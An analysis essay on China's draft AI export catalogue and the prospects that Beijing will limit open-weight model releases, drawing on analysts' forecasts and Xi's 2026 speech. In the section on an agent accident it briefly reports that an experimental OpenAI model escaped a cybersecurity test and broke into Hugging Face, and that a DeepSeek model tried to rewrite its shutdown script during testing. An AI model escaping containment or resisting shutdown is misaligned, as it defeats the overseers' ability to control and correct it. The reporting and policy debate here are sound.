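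The start-up behind Manus, an AI agent that attracted wide attention in early 2025, is the obvious example. According to 南风窗, the start-up moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and in December the American company Meta announced that it would buy the start-up for 2 to 2.5 billion dollars. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 the government blocked the purchase, and in August Manus said it was independent again. The case fits almost exactly the third situation in which companies must now register, which is when control of a technology passes to a foreign entity.

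The law gives the ministry some reason to emphasise security, even if it has other aims. The 2023 catalogue's grounds for prohibiting an export include national security, the public interest, human health and the environment. They don't explicitly include commercial advantage, although "public interest" is broad enough that it might cover it.

The thresholds for large models fit the commercial aim better than the safety one. They depend on size, training compute and rank, so they identify the models that are most expensive to reproduce. Those models also tend to be better at hacking, so the thresholds have some safety value. But a smaller model trained specifically to give advice on biological weapons would not meet any of them unless it had also been trained on sensitive data.

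Neither motive explains why open releases get such light treatment, since publishing a model's weights gives valuable technology to foreign competitors and to the non-state groups that worry the ministry. The spokesperson's explanation is that China wants to support an open-source "innovation ecosystem". Yuyuan Tantian also argues that testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a company doesn't need to be a leader to check a model's risks. Both are reasonable arguments for openness, and together they suggest that the government currently values spreading Chinese models more than keeping any one of them secret.

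Yuyuan Tantian also contrasts China's approach with American rules that treat countries differently, and says that China regulates the act of exporting by objective standards. This is mostly fair, but the ministry promises extra help with exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so the destination will make some difference.

### From draft to final catalogue

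The draft changed considerably before the public saw it. Officials began work in the first half of 2026 and consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers at the firm Dacheng who took part, told Yuyuan Tantian that the drafters kept adjusting the AI entries as the industry developed and accepted many of the companies' suggestions.

The restrictions under consideration appear to have become much milder. AsiaOne cites a July Reuters report that officials had discussed with major technology companies whether to restrict overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The October draft does not restrict online access and offers automatic licences for open release. Companies probably had some influence, since both changes protect their foreign business.

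Comments closed on 15 November, but the ministries' announcement gave no date for the final catalogue. No final version had appeared by 28 October, when Token Runner checked the ministry's website. Until one takes effect, the licensing rules for the newly listed technologies remain proposals, and a company that wants to publish a listed model only has to register. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro during this period, so the registration requirement has not stopped Chinese companies from publishing very strong models.

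Companies now mainly want clearer operating instructions, according to Yuyuan Tantian. For open releases, the most useful instruction would cover how to fill in the recipient field on a form when anyone with an internet connection can download the release.

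## Is Beijing likely to limit open releases further?

Beijing will probably let companies keep publishing most of their models but ask for more checks on the strongest ones. In July 2026, after news of closed-door meetings between officials and AI companies, several analysts predicted tight limits, but the October export proposal was milder than they had forecast. A damaging cyberattack traced to a Chinese model is the event most likely to bring stricter limits.

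### What Xi said in Shanghai

Xi Jinping addressed the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. The official bilingual text of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), has four points. In the first, on openness, he asks countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (鼓励开源开放、合作共享). In the second, on security, he says AI must be "secure and controllable" (安全可控) and always under human control. He calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response systems to prevent malicious use. He doesn't say which aim takes priority if an open model turns out to be dangerous.

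Many observers were listening to Xi's speech for a retreat from open models. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that the Wall Street Journal and others took him to be endorsing open-source models, which seemed to some to settle whether Beijing would limit open releases. Alibaba had kept Qwen3.7 closed, but two days after the speech it said that Qwen3.8 would be open. According to the article, Xi's speech was the likely reason, although Alibaba also wanted a share of the revenue of other companies that host its models.

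Webster, writing in August, reads the first two points together. Xi has said since 2014 that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and a key Chinese regulation on generative AI commits the state to emphasizing both equally. The phrase "open source and openness" also covers more than language models. It dates from China's 2017 AI plan, before large language models existed, and The Strategist found the state news agency Xinhua using it for chip designs in March 2026. Xi could therefore keep his promise by sharing software, data and smaller models while the weights of the strongest models stayed private.

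Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, considers Xi's line on open source a clear endorsement but not a new one, since China's Global AI Governance Initiative included something similar in 2023. He had expected a stronger statement if leaders were fully committed, because open models are China's best selling point abroad. Xi also began his conclusion with a classical saying about wise people adapting to change, which Sheehan tentatively reads as a readiness to change course.

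Xi then called for better measures against loss of control (防范失控). In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says this is his first known use of the phrase specifically about AI. Sheehan cautions that Chinese officials also use the phrase for industrial systems that go wrong. Webster's reading is the most convincing, because Xi's words would support either continued releases or new limits.

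### How the forecasts have held up

In *Two Loops*, a March 2026 paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, Luong wrote that China had gone "all in" on open source. She argued that low prices and open weights attract users, whose improvements then attract more users. By then, developers had built over 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Meinhardt and Nong were more cautious in December 2025, warning that government support for open weights might not continue.

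Expectations shifted on 7 July, when Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), the options went as far as barring public release. Three forecasts of restriction followed within a week:

- **8 July:** Mark Witzke, a researcher on US–China technology policy, told Shen that China might find open models too dangerous to release as they approached the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos.
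- **9 July:** FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from an American think tank, interpreted the talks as a sign of growing concern about hacking.
- **14 July:** Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, thought China was choosing to guard its best technology as a national asset.

After Xi's speech, more analysts expected a mix of openness and control. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that officials would probably test models more before release and set stricter rules on what companies could publish. In Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026), she wrote that they would not abandon open source, because its popularity gives China a rare chance to get other countries to build on Chinese technology.

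The most specific forecast is from Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (13 August 2026). They expected companies to release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones in China. Their evidence included a three-tier plan that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented in May at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court.

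Like Chen's plan, the October draft leaves most AI technology free to export, restricts some and prohibits a little. But Chen wanted a security assessment for frontier models, while the ministry offers automatic licences for open releases. Jamison's forecast matches the draft less closely, because the draft also exempts access through APIs, as AsiaOne reported. Commentators disagreed about the direction of policy. Catherine Thorbecke, in a Straits Times column, treated the draft mainly as a show of power, while Vivek Chilukuri of the think tank CNAS saw a potential shift away from open weights.

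All these forecasts came before DeepSeek adopted its own conditions for publishing its strongest weights, which Liu reported on 4 December. Webster had allowed for this possibility. If companies hold back dangerous models themselves, officials have less reason to intervene, but they could also impose the companies' existing conditions on everyone.

### Political content

Webster thinks the Communist Party is unlikely to restrict open models once dissidents can use them to organise, though people often predict that it will. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China has to use platforms that check identities and monitor users, whatever software wrote the message. Chinese developers also train some political discipline into the weights, and the most capable models need expensive hardware.

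The existing rules support his view, since they control political content by regulating public services, not by stopping downloads.

Fear of politically damaging hacks could still lead Beijing to limit open releases. In ChinaTalk's July podcast *Kimi and Xi*, Jordan Schneider suggests that someone with a few million dollars and a grudge could use an open model to steal and publish embarrassing government secrets. Such a leak would threaten the Party more directly than a chatbot that criticises it. Schneider recalls that the New York Times' 2012 reporting on the wealth of people close to elite politicians changed how officials thought about public access to foreign news.

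### Cyberattacks on Chinese systems

Webster considers it entirely possible that hacking will lead Beijing to limit open releases, but the threshold may be higher than outsiders expect. Chinese officials already know that foreign states can spy on and sabotage their systems, so a better hacking model worsens a problem they already know about. Besides the model, an attacker needs skill, computing power and a reason to attack China. Mythos, for example, found old flaws in widely used software with the help of Anthropic's security experts and computers.

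An engineer at Zhipu (Z.ai) made a similar argument to Cheung and Wang: few people can run the largest models at a dangerous scale, and the United States, which can do so, already has stronger models. Zhipu has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The argument also leaves out criminals who rent machines, although ChinaTalk's panel suggests that cloud companies could refuse to serve them.

Damage to China's reputation might worry officials more. Lawfare predicted in July that hackers would use very capable open models in ways that embarrassed the Party, and that regulators would then restrict releases. Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk imagines hackers shutting down a Chinese-built nuclear reactor in a country such as Pakistan. Webster compares the possible reaction to the blame China received over Covid.

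In August, Webster asked whether officials would accept an open release as capable as Mythos. Z.ai soon released GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos 5 on one test of software vulnerabilities, and officials do not appear to have tried to block it. One test is not enough to show that the two models are equally capable, but the release suggests that officials would not ban a model for strong hacking ability alone.

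Nobody yet knows how officials would react to a disaster. Attackers can also hide which model they used, so even a serious attack might not produce the clear blame that these forecasts depend on.

### Biological misuse

Webster says even a safe laboratory demonstration that an open model can help someone create a new pathogen could persuade leaders to act. He stresses that they would have options besides banning the release of weights, such as removing key information from the training data or training models to refuse dangerous requests.

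Removing the information is the more durable option for open models. TC260 already recommends this for sensitive weapons data, so officials could make it a requirement and let releases continue.

The legal scholar Huang Li wants a firmer limit. Cheung and Wang describe her proposal for a "negative list" of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would cover models that could help people work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, and models whose published parameters people could use to find flaws in computer systems. The biological criterion could be fairly narrow if regulators had good tests, but the criterion on system flaws could cover most strong coding models, including GLM-5.3.

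Test results so far, including Concordia AI's on DeepSeek's V4 Pro, justify concern but don't point to an imminent ban.

### An accident with agents

Several Chinese experts have told Webster that the Americans will probably run into loss of control first, because leading Chinese models are roughly six months behind. Officials could then block the next Chinese release or require a specific fix before allowing it.

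An accident in the summer of 2026 fits this argument. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) describes how an experimental OpenAI model escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. TC260 included such cases in Framework 3.0 that September, and the October draft covers advanced agents, but Chinese companies kept publishing weights. The accident also helped the case for openness, because Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model only after commercial American ones refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

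A six-month lag helps only if officials recognise the danger before a company publishes the weights. Warnings no longer come only from America. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek published its policy about a week after Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its shutdown script, though the timing does not prove that the test prompted the policy.

An accident might also lead to limits on agents instead of weights. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the software around a model that lets it open files and run code. Chinese agencies have already put limits on the open-source agent OpenClaw. But after a major incident, officials might act before establishing whether the model or the software was at fault. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested to Webster that they could stop the most advanced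 open releases while allowing others.

### Keeping the best models at home

Officials may also restrict the release of weights because the weights are valuable. According to Cheung and Wang, officials at the July meetings raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Arcesati could not tell whether the talks reflected fear of unsafe AI or of losing know-how. The October draft fits the fear of losing know-how better, since most of its thresholds identify models that are expensive to reproduce.

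ChinaTalk's Irene Zhang describes an extreme scenario in which a Chinese laboratory builds a model far better than its predecessors. The government takes the model for its own use, partly nationalises the company and allows it to publish only a weakened version. Three of her colleagues each gave this a 15% chance. Zhang argues that China could withstand this because it has many laboratories, and another would eventually release something as good. But the government would then soon lose its exclusive advantage, unless it took over the other laboratories' models too.

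For now, China's shortage of computing power favours openness. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Open weights let developers around the world improve Chinese models, and they help Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to those models. China Policy cites a May 2026 report in Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal, that praised open source as a way to combine many people's efforts.

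Cheung and Wang also argue that open weights suit China's security needs, because the government, banks and the military can run models offline without depending on a foreign provider. This is a good reason to give Chinese institutions the weights, but a company could do that privately without publishing them.

Foreign influence is a better reason to publish models. China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in July. Twenty-nine countries joined as its first members, and much of what they stand to gain is access to Chinese models. A Zhipu executive has said American customers won't accept a Chinese company's API, so his company has to release its models openly to enter that market.

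These advantages would remain if Chinese laboratories overtook American ones, but rivals could then learn more from the weights, so secrecy would become more valuable. The Strategist predicts that China will keep sharing a wide range of AI technology but will be less willing to publish a frontier model of unprecedented power.

### Which tools could officials use?

Webster has no doubt that the government can stop companies from publishing weights. Its tools for doing so differ in how quickly they work and in whether officials have used them before.

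| Tool | Closest precedent | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Binding standard based on the Frameworks | Labels on AI-generated content | A reliable test and a rule that applies it to publication |
| Filing for published weights | Filing for public AI services | A change to the Interim Measures, or a new law |
| Export licences | Licences for other restricted technologies | A final catalogue, then stricter terms for open releases |
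| Informal guidance | The July meetings with AI companies | A conversation |

The labelling requirement shows how fast a Framework can lead to binding rules. Providers had to start labelling AI-generated content in September 2025, a year after TC260 published Framework 1.0. If a testing rule followed Framework 3.0 at the same speed, it would take effect around September 2027.

A rule for open weights would probably take longer. Labels serve the government's long-standing interest in controlling content, and inspectors can easily check for them. Dangerous abilities are much harder to measure, and Sheehan and Singer describe the science of evaluating them as immature. TC260 quickly sought drafters for a risk-grading standard after Framework 2.0, but that is still a long way from a binding rule. Framework 2.0's warnings about open models are almost fifteen months old and do not appear to have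 led to a binding rule on publishing weights.

Extending the filing requirement to model weights would use a procedure that officials and companies already know. However, Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk thinks regulators do not check models' hacking or biological abilities, so officials would have to add new tests. Zhang suspects that the CAC learns more from informal contact with laboratories than the written procedure suggests. Even Beijing's shortened two-month filing process would seriously delay a company like Moonshot, which planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within days of the model's launch.

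Export controls are the tool closest to being used. Companies have had to register listed exports since the day the ministries announced the draft catalogue, which shows how quickly officials can impose a procedural duty. Once the catalogue is final, officials could narrow an existing exception so that the strongest open models need an ordinary licence instead of an automatic one.

Informal guidance is faster still and needs no published rule. It works best on large companies that depend on officials' goodwill, and less well on small groups that republish altered models. It is also hard to detect from outside, because a company privately asked to hold back a model could present the decision as commercial, and foreign users might never learn that China's policy had changed.
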